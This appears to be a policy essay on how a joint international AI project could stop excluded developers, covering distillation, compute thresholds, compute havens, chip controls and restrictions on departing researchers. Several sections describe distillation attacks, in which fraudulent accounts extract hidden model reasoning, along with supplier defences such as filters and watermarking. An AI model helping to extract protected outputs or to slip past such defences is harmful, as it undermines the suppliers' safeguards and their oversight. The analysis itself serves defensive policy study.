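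Training on the teacher's written answers requires only ordinary access. The answers show that the teacher wrote "mat", but not that "sofa" was half as likely, so the student learns less from each token and needs more text. Most of what people now call distillation works this way. Interconnects describes text written by other models as arguably AI researchers' most useful tool for everyday improvements.

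The teacher's reasoning is more valuable than its answers because a student trained on it can learn how to break down a problem or correct a mistake. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply. An outsider can get it with permission only if the supplier displays it or the teacher is an open-weight model, but Anthropic and OpenAI have accused competitors of extracting hidden reasoning without permission. Google used to show users Gemini's reasoning but then hid it, probably because it feared distillation.

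During reinforcement learning, a developer can also use the teacher to grade each of the student's attempts against a list of criteria. Ordinary API access is enough, though the developer needs it throughout the training run. The student has to generate the attempts itself, which takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so this method would do little for a company short of chips.

### How much ability carries over

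*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's reasoning. It separately trained another copy of the Alibaba model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher model.

| Model | Competition maths, AIME 2024 (%) | Science questions, GPQA Diamond (%) | Programming, LiveCodeBench (%) |
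|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student trained on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same model without a teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The student model reached 87 to 91 per cent of its teacher's scores and scored much higher than the model that learned by itself. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that advancing beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

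Distillation can work with very little data. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), trained another 32-billion-weight Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by Gemini. This raised the model's score on the same maths competition from 27 to 50 per cent. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, few enough chips to escape registration under Scher and colleagues' draft. The model probably already had the mathematical knowledge and learned to reason for longer, since 1,000 examples can't have taught it much mathematics. An excluded developer would therefore need a good base model to benefit from this method.

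Small student models gain less from distillation, and using a better teacher can even make the student worse. Li, Yue and colleagues found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) that models with up to 3 billion weights often learned more from short, simple solutions than from a strong teacher's long ones. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, and that this limit is higher for larger students.

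These experiments mostly measured language prediction, or performance on mathematics, science and programming problems with easily checked answers, so they are weak evidence about work that takes days and involves many tools. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but not its factual accuracy, and improved little on tasks that their training data didn't cover. Reasoning data have since made distillation much more powerful, but a student model still learns mainly what its developer thought to ask about.

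### Should a treaty count the teacher's compute?

Suppose an excluded developer takes a student model that uses 30 billion weights for each token and trains it on 100 billion tokens of the project's output. The usual formula, six times the weights times the tokens, gives 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP for the run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the developer would have to report the run and get approval, but the run would be well below the 10^23 FLOP at which the draft bans post-training. Sixteen H100s could finish it in about a month. With half as much text, the run would take 9 × 10^21 FLOP, and the developer wouldn't have to report it.

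The teacher may use more computation than the student. Producing a token takes roughly two operations for each weight in use, so a teacher using 300 billion weights would need 6 × 10^22 FLOP to generate the 100 billion tokens. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so generating text for someone else's model is inference and would not count towards the student's limit.

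Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that neither the US executive order nor the EU's AI Act dealt with distillation. They suggest two remedies. A regulator could treat a student model as above the threshold whenever its teacher model is, even if training the student took very little compute. Or it could lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves, which they estimate at up to a factor of ten.

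Their first remedy suits the rules they had in mind, which only require testing and reporting. Combined with a ban, it would outlaw every student model distilled from the project's model, even one small enough to run on a phone. A treaty that added the teacher's training compute to the student's would have the same effect. Lowering the threshold is less drastic. Scher and colleagues' limit on post-training would fall to 10^22 FLOP for distilled models, which would prohibit the run in the example but allow the one with half as much text.

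The evidence for the tenfold figure is weak, though. The figure comes partly from language models from 2019 and 2020 that were smaller than the models they were distilled from, and it depends on the assumption that a model a tenth the size takes a tenth of the compute to train. One experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos chart showed a saving of 60 per cent, which is a reduction by a factor of two and a half. They acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure the saving.

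Some adjustment is still justified. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is generally not worth it for a developer that has to train a teacher just to produce one student. An excluded developer would not have to, because the project would already have trained the teacher. A treaty that counted only the student's training would therefore underestimate what the developer could achieve. The best rule would probably be that developers must name any teacher they used, the student is subject to a lower threshold, and inspectors test the result.

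Inspectors would also need a way to check the declaration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing compute rule has an independent technical check against developers using distillation to get around it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors could examine training data only for runs above 10^22 FLOP. The draft also restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" its thresholds, but this may not cover distillation, because companies mostly use it to cut costs.

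### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic said it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, in some cases with confirmation from other firms. According to Anthropic, MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic launched a new model, and redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

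In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese developers, adding Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and gave much larger figures, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
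| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure reported |

OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* later reported anonymous claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro.

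Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. Z.ai did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about the October claims, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Nobody has published the server logs, account records or training data that would let outsiders check the accusations. Two models may also give similar answers for reasons other than copying. Fortune (2026) noted that theft is hard to separate from standard industry practice.

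Interconnects accepted the February accusations but doubted that the data had been crucial to the Chinese companies' progress, partly because training on outputs from the wrong teacher model can make the student model worse. It considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. But it estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably.

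The September figures weaken that argument. On the same assumption, Alibaba would have collected at least 1.5 trillion tokens, several times as much as the two companies in February. Training a student model with 30 billion active weights on all of it would take 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Scher and colleagues' limit on post-training. But these figures only measure how much text the companies may have taken, and nobody outside the companies knows how much it improved their models.

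Anthropic has an interest in the answer, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that distillation undermines them. Its most specific example of distillation is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which a US government testing centre judged the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. Anthropic says Z.ai distilled hacking abilities from American models while developing it, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Z.ai attributes the improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training. Distillation is a kind of post-training, so this is compatible with Anthropic's account but doesn't confirm it.

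The US government supported the companies. In an advisory on 8 September, American agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese firms of extracting abilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the disclosures don't quantify how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on the practice. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. A joint project that excluded Chinese companies could face the same dispute.

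### How well could the project defend its model?

Hiding the model's reasoning is the most promising technical defence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new protections, mostly for Claude's reasoning, cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* cautions that Anthropic measured this itself, on its own platform, and that no one has audited the result. Anthropic also says it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new protections, and it expects the contest with distillers to continue indefinitely.

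Some of the activity may have moved elsewhere. IBTimes UK reports that the restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose API was supposedly less well protected. A project with a monopoly wouldn't have this problem, because developers would have no other frontier supplier to turn to. But if it licensed companies in several countries to sell its model, each would need equally good defences.

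The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic because of these protections. Its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, but that could still be up to a million in every billion. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. Customers of a monopoly would have no other supplier if the filter blocked them by mistake. They would also find it harder to check an answer without seeing the reasoning behind it.

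Checking customers' identities would do less to prevent distillation than it does now. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer has no legitimate reason to have an account. But many excluded developers would be legitimate customers of the joint project, with products that needed millions of answers a day. To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar requests that focus on a few valuable abilities, but a successful coding product could generate much the same traffic.

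Usage limits have a similar weakness. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, 100 billion tokens would take 10 million exchanges, which is a lot for an individual but not for a large software company. Price wouldn't stop a serious competitor either. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. At that rate, 100 billion tokens would cost $1 million, while a leading training run costs a billion dollars or more.

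The project could also make its model less helpful to anyone building a competing one. In June 2026, Anthropic announced safeguards of this kind for Claude Fable 5. It said users would not be able to see when the safeguards were active, and expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (quoted in Willison 2026). If a sole supplier used hidden safeguards like these, its customers could never be sure whether a poor answer was due to the model's limits or to deliberate restriction. The project should at least tell an appeals body when it uses such measures.

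Marking the outputs would help to prove copying afterwards. A supplier can make its model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a statistical test can detect. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that a model trained on marked text can pick up traces of the pattern. In some tests, these traces were detectable with high confidence when only 5 per cent of the training text was marked. Inspectors would have to examine the suspected copy to find them, and marking wouldn't prevent the copying.

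AI developers' main legal protection against distillation is currently their contracts with customers. OpenAI's terms generally prohibit customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms have a similar rule. These terms bind only the customers that accepted them, and a supplier may be unable to enforce a judgment abroad. Interconnects wrote in February that no one had taken action against smaller model builders, although the rules had existed for years.

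Trade-secret law might add some protection for hidden reasoning. An owner must take reasonable steps to keep a secret, which is easier to show for reasoning it conceals than for answers it sells to millions of people. American law allows reverse engineering, but not obtaining a secret by misrepresentation or by breaching a duty of confidence. Member states could avoid much of this uncertainty by making unauthorised distillation of the project's model an offence, which would work against companies within their own borders.

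The project's surest defence would be to keep its best model for internal use and sell only an older one, so that outsiders could distil only the older model. Scher and colleagues mention that a halt agreement could also bar countries outside it from using AI models through APIs. But application developers with access only to an outdated model would be worse off, and so would hospitals, schools and researchers with no interest in training a competitor.

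### Sharing the benefits also shares the training data

Belfield wants a joint project to distribute the benefits of AI widely, partly because this would make it more legitimate than one run by a single company or country. That means serving a useful model to as many people as possible. The model's answers would be the text a competitor needs for distillation, and the more customers there were, the harder it would be to notice the few who kept the answers for training.

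Restricting access to the project's models would slow competitors, but it would give excluded companies and countries a stronger reason to build their own. It could also undermine the project's case for a monopoly, because governments that forbid everyone else to train frontier models would find it hard to justify keeping their own models to themselves.

The project could reduce the conflict by restricting some abilities more than others. It could sell general help with writing, medicine or ordinary programming to almost anyone, with the model's reasoning hidden, and accept that some student models would acquire these abilities. It could reserve advanced hacking, dangerous biology and AI research for a small number of users whose identity and purpose it had checked. Programming would be hard to classify because it is both a popular product and a large part of AI research. Anthropic also warns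 that student models are unlikely to inherit their teacher's safeguards, so when deciding what to sell widely, the project would have to assume that someone will eventually offer the same abilities without restrictions.

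## Could excluded companies move to countries outside the agreement?

A ban on training or distillation applies only where a government enforces it, so an excluded developer might try to move to a country that has not joined the agreement behind the project. Belfield calls a country that sets itself up for unregulated training a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. An AI company can move its files abroad almost as quickly as it can move money, but frontier training also needs chips and electricity, which are much harder to get there.

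### What has to move

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company whose home government does not intervene.

| What moves | How long it might take | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | About an hour | Export controls |
| Legal seat | Days or weeks to register a new company | Approval for transferring the old company's assets |
| Customers | No time, if they already buy online | Members closing their markets |
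| Staff | Weeks to months | Visas, and people who don't want to go |
| Chips | Weeks | Members' permission |
| A site with enough power | Months at best, usually years | Power stations and grid connections |

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 5.6 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send abroad in 75 minutes. Sending weights abroad might be illegal, though. Scher and colleagues note that under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as an export. The US government's order of June 2026 against foreign access to two Anthropic models took effect the same day. A similar order could forbid an American laboratory to send weights to a subsidiary abroad, but it would be useless if the laboratory had already sent them.

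Transporting the chips would be easy, but finding a site with enough power for them would be hard. A 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 290,000 H100s. In servers of eight, each weighing about 130 kilograms, these would weigh about 4,700 tonnes and take 40 to 50 flights by a large cargo plane. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and roughly twice that with the rest of the server and the cooling, so the site would need about 400 megawatts.

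Few places have that much spare electricity. xAI says it installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but it used an existing factory building and brought in gas turbines. A host country with a prepared site could perhaps match that speed, but if it had to build a power station first, it would need years, and the chips would be nearly obsolete by then.

A 10^24 FLOP run needs a thousandth of this, or 290 chips in 37 servers that weigh under five tonnes and draw about 0.4 megawatts. Moving to a country outside the agreement would therefore be much easier for a company escaping MAGIC's ceiling than for one escaping Forethought's.

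Some companies could rent chips abroad instead of shipping their own. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there and used them to train a model on the data from the drives. If each server held eight H100s, the servers could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 12 days, but a 10^27 FLOP run would take 33 years.

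### How members could keep chips out of a haven

Members have the most influence through the supply of new chips. TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues, and probably only two or three of its plants can make most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that these chips need. A country that took in excluded companies could hardly build such a supply chain in secret, and any chips it had stockpiled would soon be outdated.

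Scher and colleagues would restrict chipmaking machines even more tightly than chips. Members would need the consent of both the United States and China to sell the machines to each other, because a factory can keep producing chips after its host country leaves the agreement. The two countries could also cap the world's annual chip production to keep members from stockpiling chips before leaving.

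Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not among the founders of Forethought's project, so the treaty would not oblige TSMC to refuse an order from a haven unless Taiwan joined later. It could do so as "Chinese Taipei" and perhaps get equity at a reduced rate in return for chip factories. Even if Taiwan had not joined, the founders could pressure TSMC, which depends on Dutch machines, and the United States already claims authority over many foreign-made chips that rely on American technology.

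Members would also have to prevent smuggling. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity and recording each transfer in a registry. The registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded owner would be responsible, so sellers would have a reason to check their buyers. Auditors would inspect random samples, which would probably expose a diversion large enough for frontier training.

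The chip could help to confirm its location. A trusted computer nearby would send it a coded challenge and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 1,000 kilometres farther away than it should be would add that distance each way and reply about 10 milliseconds late. A smuggler couldn't make the reply arrive sooner. Belfield also describes chips that slow down or stop unless their electronic certificate is regularly renewed. Manufacturers would have to build most of these features into new chips, so a haven could keep using older chips that lack them.

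Renting chips is harder to control. Scher and colleagues would let people in non-member states rent chips in member countries, where inspectors could watch for illegal training, and they mention banning such rentals completely as a further step. Neither measure would cover a data centre in a non-member state. To prevent companies from renting chips there, members would have to stop the data centre's owner from buying them. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would do this by allowing large chip exports only to countries whose safeguards an international agency had approved.

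He acknowledges that such controls encourage smuggling, domestic chip production and research on algorithms that need less compute. In 2024 he thought there was fairly little smuggling, but his estimate is weak evidence about a future in which the world's richest AI companies might be among the buyers.

### Rewards and penalties for the host

Under Forethought's draft treaty, a non-member state would be "in good standing" if it had not tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission and had not attacked a member, including by cyberattack. It would then receive part of the project's profits, have access to the project's models and be able to trade in new products developed by AI. Members would also promise not to use AI against the state's sovereignty and to give it a fair share of any resources that became valuable. A country no longer in good standing would lose all of this and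 be cut off from AI-related trade.

The money would matter more to large countries than to small ones. Forethought's proposal would reserve 10 per cent of the project's equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If the project paid out $100 billion in a year and 190 countries qualified, a country of one million people would get about $27 million and India about $900 million. A rich small state could easily give up $27 million to attract a frontier laboratory, so deterring it would depend on the threat to its trade.

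The draft also leaves a loophole for havens. Non-members must not "themselves" have tried to train a model above the threshold, but the draft doesn't specify whether this covers private companies on their territory, so a host country could claim that it had trained nothing. The members would decide by a two-thirds vote, and the United States, with 52 per cent of the vote, could protect a friendly host. A better rule would make each state responsible for all training within its borders. Scher and colleagues' draft does this for its members, even when a company in one country employs someone in another who operates chips in a third.

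*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would put the host country's wider economy at risk. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or AI projects, against international standards. Certified countries could ban imports from uncertified ones if AI was used in the goods' supply chain. In a stronger version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Carmakers and drug companies in a country that hosted a relocated laboratory could then lose their export markets, even if they had no connection to the laboratory.

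The design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* draws on existing international bodies, including the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering. The task force put the United Arab Emirates on its list for increased monitoring in 2022 and took it off in 2024, after the country had tightened its controls. That is encouraging because the Emirates is the kind of rich, energy-producing state that might attract an AI laboratory.

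Import bans would be harder to apply to AI than to most products. A customs officer can't tell whether a gearbox's designers used a forbidden model. If members banned all goods from a country on suspicion, they would hurt their own importers and probably face a dispute at the World Trade Organization. People could also download open-weight models from that country without anything passing through customs.

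Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets out how members would respond to credible evidence that any state or company, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence or about to start. Except in emergencies, members would begin with measures such as sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, members could sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

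A state that took such action would have to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It could not use the action to gain territory or overthrow a government. The agreement's council, at first made up of the United States and China, would review each case, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and the air strikes of June 2025 as precedents.

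A host country that had never joined would not have consented to any of this. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers reject its use against a threat that is still developing. Members of a joint project would also have a weaker case than members of a halt, who all give up superintelligence and can argue that anyone who builds it endangers everyone. Because the project's members would be building it themselves, they would have to argue that only other people's versions were too dangerous, and the host could reply that they were bombing a competitor. Sanctions and visa bans are therefore much more plausible than air strikes for a joint project.

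### Manus, from Beijing to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as booking a trip or sorting job applications. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022 and launched Manus in March 2025. The American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in April, and in July the company moved to Singapore under American pressure, according to Caixin Global (2026). Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reports that the company cut its Chinese team drastically and ended its services in China. In December, Meta announced that it was buying the company, reportedly for about $2 billion.

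China's National Development and Reform Commission began a security review the next month. In March 2026 two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, went to Beijing to meet regulators, who then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). Their former employees kept working at Meta's office in Singapore. On 27 April the commission prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it, in a one-line statement quoted in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026).

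Meta had already completed its purchase of Manus when China blocked the deal, and *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) reported that it was unclear how anyone could reverse the purchase. By June, Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026). Tencent, ZhenFund and other earlier shareholders then bought the company back for $2 billion, and it began operating independently again under its founders on 1 September (Caixin, *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*, 2026). Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante* still described it as based in Singapore.

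China reversed the sale of Manus to Meta but did not reverse the company's move to Singapore. It had no power over Singapore's courts, but it had leverage because two of the founders were in Beijing and Meta earned about a tenth of its 2024 revenue from advertisers in China. The commission did not explain its decision publicly. Jason Jia, a consultant at the Zhong Lun law firm, told Caixin Global that the relocation and the transfer of data abroad had been important triggers, and that some of Manus's technology fell under Chinese export restrictions. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that other Chinese founders can no longer count on being able to raise foreign money by moving to Singapore.

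The Manus case is good evidence that a home government can keep control over founders and buyers after a company has left. It is weaker evidence about moving a frontier laboratory, because Manus ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and had no huge training site to relocate. A frontier laboratory would leave much more behind for its home government to seize or block. American law also applies to citizens abroad in a related field, and since 2022 has restricted their work for advanced chip factories in China.

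### Why a state might shelter a laboratory, or refuse

A host country would gain investment, skilled workers and a model that the project's members could not switch off. It might also gain bargaining power. Forethought expects the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines to win a place in the project partly by threatening to withhold those supplies, close their markets or start a rival programme. A state with no part in the chip supply chain can't threaten to withhold chips, but hosting a laboratory would make its threat to start a rival programme credible. It could then offer to close the laboratory in return for membership, so a company that moved there would risk losing its laboratory.

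The company would also have little protection against its new host government. If it could not return home, that government could demand shares, control over the model or military work. Customers in member countries might be unable to buy from it legally. An American company would give up its largest market to escape a rule that would still have let it sell applications there.

Belfield expects large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their supply. Both countries have the money and energy for a frontier site, but their existing AI data centres depend heavily on American chips and they rely on American military support, so they would have a lot to lose by breaking with a US-led project. A country already under heavy sanctions would have less to lose, but it would also have few advanced chips and would probably struggle to attract foreign researchers.

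Singapore's handling of Manus suggests that a trading state would not do much to defend a relocated company. According to a Caixin headline, Singapore's view was that nobody had broken its laws and that it respected other countries' security concerns. It let the company stay, but there is no sign that it tried to save the sale. Singapore would have even less reason to defend a company whose presence threatened its access to chips.

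### China outside an allied project

Chinese developers excluded from an allied project could stay in China, which has a large home market, a growing domestic chip industry and enough chips to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about four months. Because China already has its own laboratories, it would not need to attract a foreign one.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses about a halt, whereas a joint project would keep advancing. But they show that China's absence would matter much more than any other country's.

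The members would have few new threats to make against China. The United States and its allies already restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and a total ban would give it even more reason to replace them. Belfield thought in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from a fully independent chip supply. If he is right, chip controls could keep Chinese developers behind for some time but would not stop them. The military steps in Article XII would be reckless against a nuclear power, and the draft assumes that China helps to run the agreement.

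China could also weaken the controls on everyone else. Once it made more AI chips than it needed, it could sell the surplus to other non-member states, so havens would no longer depend on TSMC. An allied project would then have to offer China something. Belfield's agreement would let China buy advanced chips in return for verified safeguards, which is more than it gets from export controls alone. Forethought would invite China to join. Neither offer would be certain to work, but either would be more useful than threatening China as if it were a small haven.

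### Which companies could go

OpenAI and Anthropic probably could not move abroad and keep working at frontier scale once a strict agreement was in force. They could take copies of their weights and some of their researchers, but the agreement's members would control most of the chips they use. In October 2025, the six G7 countries other than the United States had only enough chips between them for about one 10^27 FLOP training run a year. A host country outside the main AI powers would need several times as many chips to support a serious competitor to the project, and would then need new ones every few years.

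A company that already had a very large data centre in a non-member state could go on training there until its chips became outdated, if its home government had no effective way to stop it. Member governments could still pressure Google and other companies with data centres around the world, because their headquarters, executives and main markets would be in member countries. A company that belonged to the host country would be much harder to pressure.

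Small developers could move far more easily. A team that fine-tuned open-weight models, distilled the project's outputs or trained a protein model might need only a few hundred chips, which it could rent. Such a team would have no reason to leave under Forethought's threshold, but it would have one under MAGIC's. Members would then have to persuade almost every country with a modest data centre to enforce MAGIC's threshold too.

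Excluded companies would find it easiest to leave before the agreement took effect. Chips that reached a country outside the agreement during the negotiations would not be in the registry and could remain useful for several years. Governments serious about a joint project would therefore need to start tracking chip exports before announcing it.

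## What could be demanded of researchers who leave excluded companies?

Governments can refuse to sell chips to a foreign laboratory, but they can't take back what its new employees already know. Someone who has worked on frontier training knows which methods work and which expensive experiments failed, and can pass on much of this in conversation. Such people usually change jobs a few at a time. But if a joint project ended frontier training at several companies at once, thousands might be looking for work in the same month, and laboratories in non-member states could try to hire them.

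Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Published contributor lists for six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, contain 2,708 names, and the estimate also allows for companies such as Anthropic that publish no such lists. Probably only a few hundred of these people are critical. In 2025 David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Governments could keep track of a few hundred people, or even 5,000, but hardly the 70,000 who attend the leading AI conferences, let alone the millions with basic technical knowledge.

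### Confidentiality, paid leave and non-competes

The mildest demand would be to keep their former employer's secrets, which most of these researchers have already agreed to do. The employer can sue them if they don't, and stealing trade secrets is also a crime. In 2020 an American judge sentenced the engineer Anthony Levandowski to 18 months in prison for taking a file about Google's self-driving cars, though Donald Trump pardoned him the next year. Proving that someone used what they remembered is much harder than proving that they took a file, and the law generally leaves employees free to use their skill and experience in a new job.

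A wind-down would also remove much of the employer's reason to sue, because a company that has given up frontier training loses little if a former employee helps a laboratory on another continent. The project could address this by buying the company's trade secrets along with the right to sue over them. It would still have to let people report violations, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would void any contract that forbade them to do so.

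A company can also keep paying departing employees for some months on condition that they don't work for anyone else. Google DeepMind has reportedly done this with staff in Britain for up to a year. If the employee breaks the agreement, the employer can stop the payments or ask a court to enforce it. German law allows such restrictions for up to two years if the employer pays at least half the person's former earnings. China has the same time limit and also requires compensation.

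Paid waiting periods work because knowledge goes out of date. After a wind-down, companies outside the project would probably discover new methods more slowly, so secrets would stay valuable for longer. The excluded company might also be unable to afford the payments, in which case the project or its member governments would have to make them.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose non-compete clauses for MAGIC's own scientists, as well as confidentiality agreements enforceable by imprisonment. As evidence that secrets can last, they point out that the US military concealed the nature of the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, one of the project's physicists, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

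MAGIC's clauses would not bind anyone at an excluded company. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has refused to enforce nearly all employee non-competes since 1872. Since 2024 its law has also explicitly covered contracts signed in other states. Congress could override California's law, but a broad non-compete would probably backfire. Someone who has spent ten years training language models may have no other profession, and a ban on doing this work in the United States would make a foreign offer more attractive.

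### Work for foreign laboratories

A narrower law could bar researchers only from jobs at unapproved frontier laboratories abroad. Under a somewhat similar American nuclear law, citizens and permanent residents need the Energy Department's permission to help certain foreign nuclear programmes, even if they share nothing secret. In 2017 a court sentenced the engineer Allen Ho to two years in prison for recruiting American experts to help a Chinese state company without that permission. Since 2022, another American law has barred people from working for foreign governments for 30 months after they leave sensitive intelligence posts.

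Such rules apply to citizens wherever they live, but prosecutors can do little to someone who never comes home. They also have no power over most foreign nationals who have left the country. A list of forbidden employers would be easier to enforce than a list of forbidden research topics, because inspectors can find out where someone works more easily than what they are researching. Governments would have to update the list whenever a laboratory changed its name or hired through a subsidiary.

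### Secrecy by law

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all data on atomic weapons and the production of their fuel were secret from the moment anyone created them, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided otherwise. This "born secret" rule applies even to people who never worked for the government or signed anything, and unauthorised disclosure can lead to prison. The narrower Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies order patent applicants not to publish or even use an invention, and they have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography.

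American courts have never settled whether the born-secret rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The rule would also suit AI less well than the bomb. In 1946 the American government controlled most of the people and laboratories that had produced the bomb's secrets, whereas private companies developed modern AI and published many of its basic methods years ago. A secrecy law could still cover unpublished methods and later discoveries.

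### Restricted research and interviews

Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself. Article VIII of their draft covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train outside monitored sites or evade the compute thresholds
- better methods of making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

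An international research-control division would classify each activity as either "controlled" or "banned". Controlled research could continue under monitoring, while banned research would have to stop. States could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, or allow anyone under their jurisdiction to conduct it. A former employee of an excluded company could therefore break the rules by giving a lecture on banned research.

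Under Article IX, each state would have an agency that kept in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, explained the rules and punished violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. The United States and China could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, perhaps with an official from the person's home country present, and monitor where they worked. Interviewing all 5,000 technical staff once a year would mean about 20 interviews per working day, which two large governments could manage.

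Interviews would have legal limits too. Under the US Constitution, people can refuse to answer questions if their answers could help convict them of a crime, unless prosecutors promise not to use those answers. Interviews could also spread the knowledge they were meant to restrict, if a researcher revealed a company's methods to a foreign interviewer.

Scher and colleagues concede that small groups using ordinary hardware could escape notice. They expect legal restrictions to work mainly because most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed. But they think penalties may need to be severe, and suggest states might consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

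The boundary of banned research remains vague. In an online discussion of the draft, a co-author admitted that the team did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII. A reader had suggested banning any system that still works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. That would catch general learning methods, but also many ordinary statistical tools.

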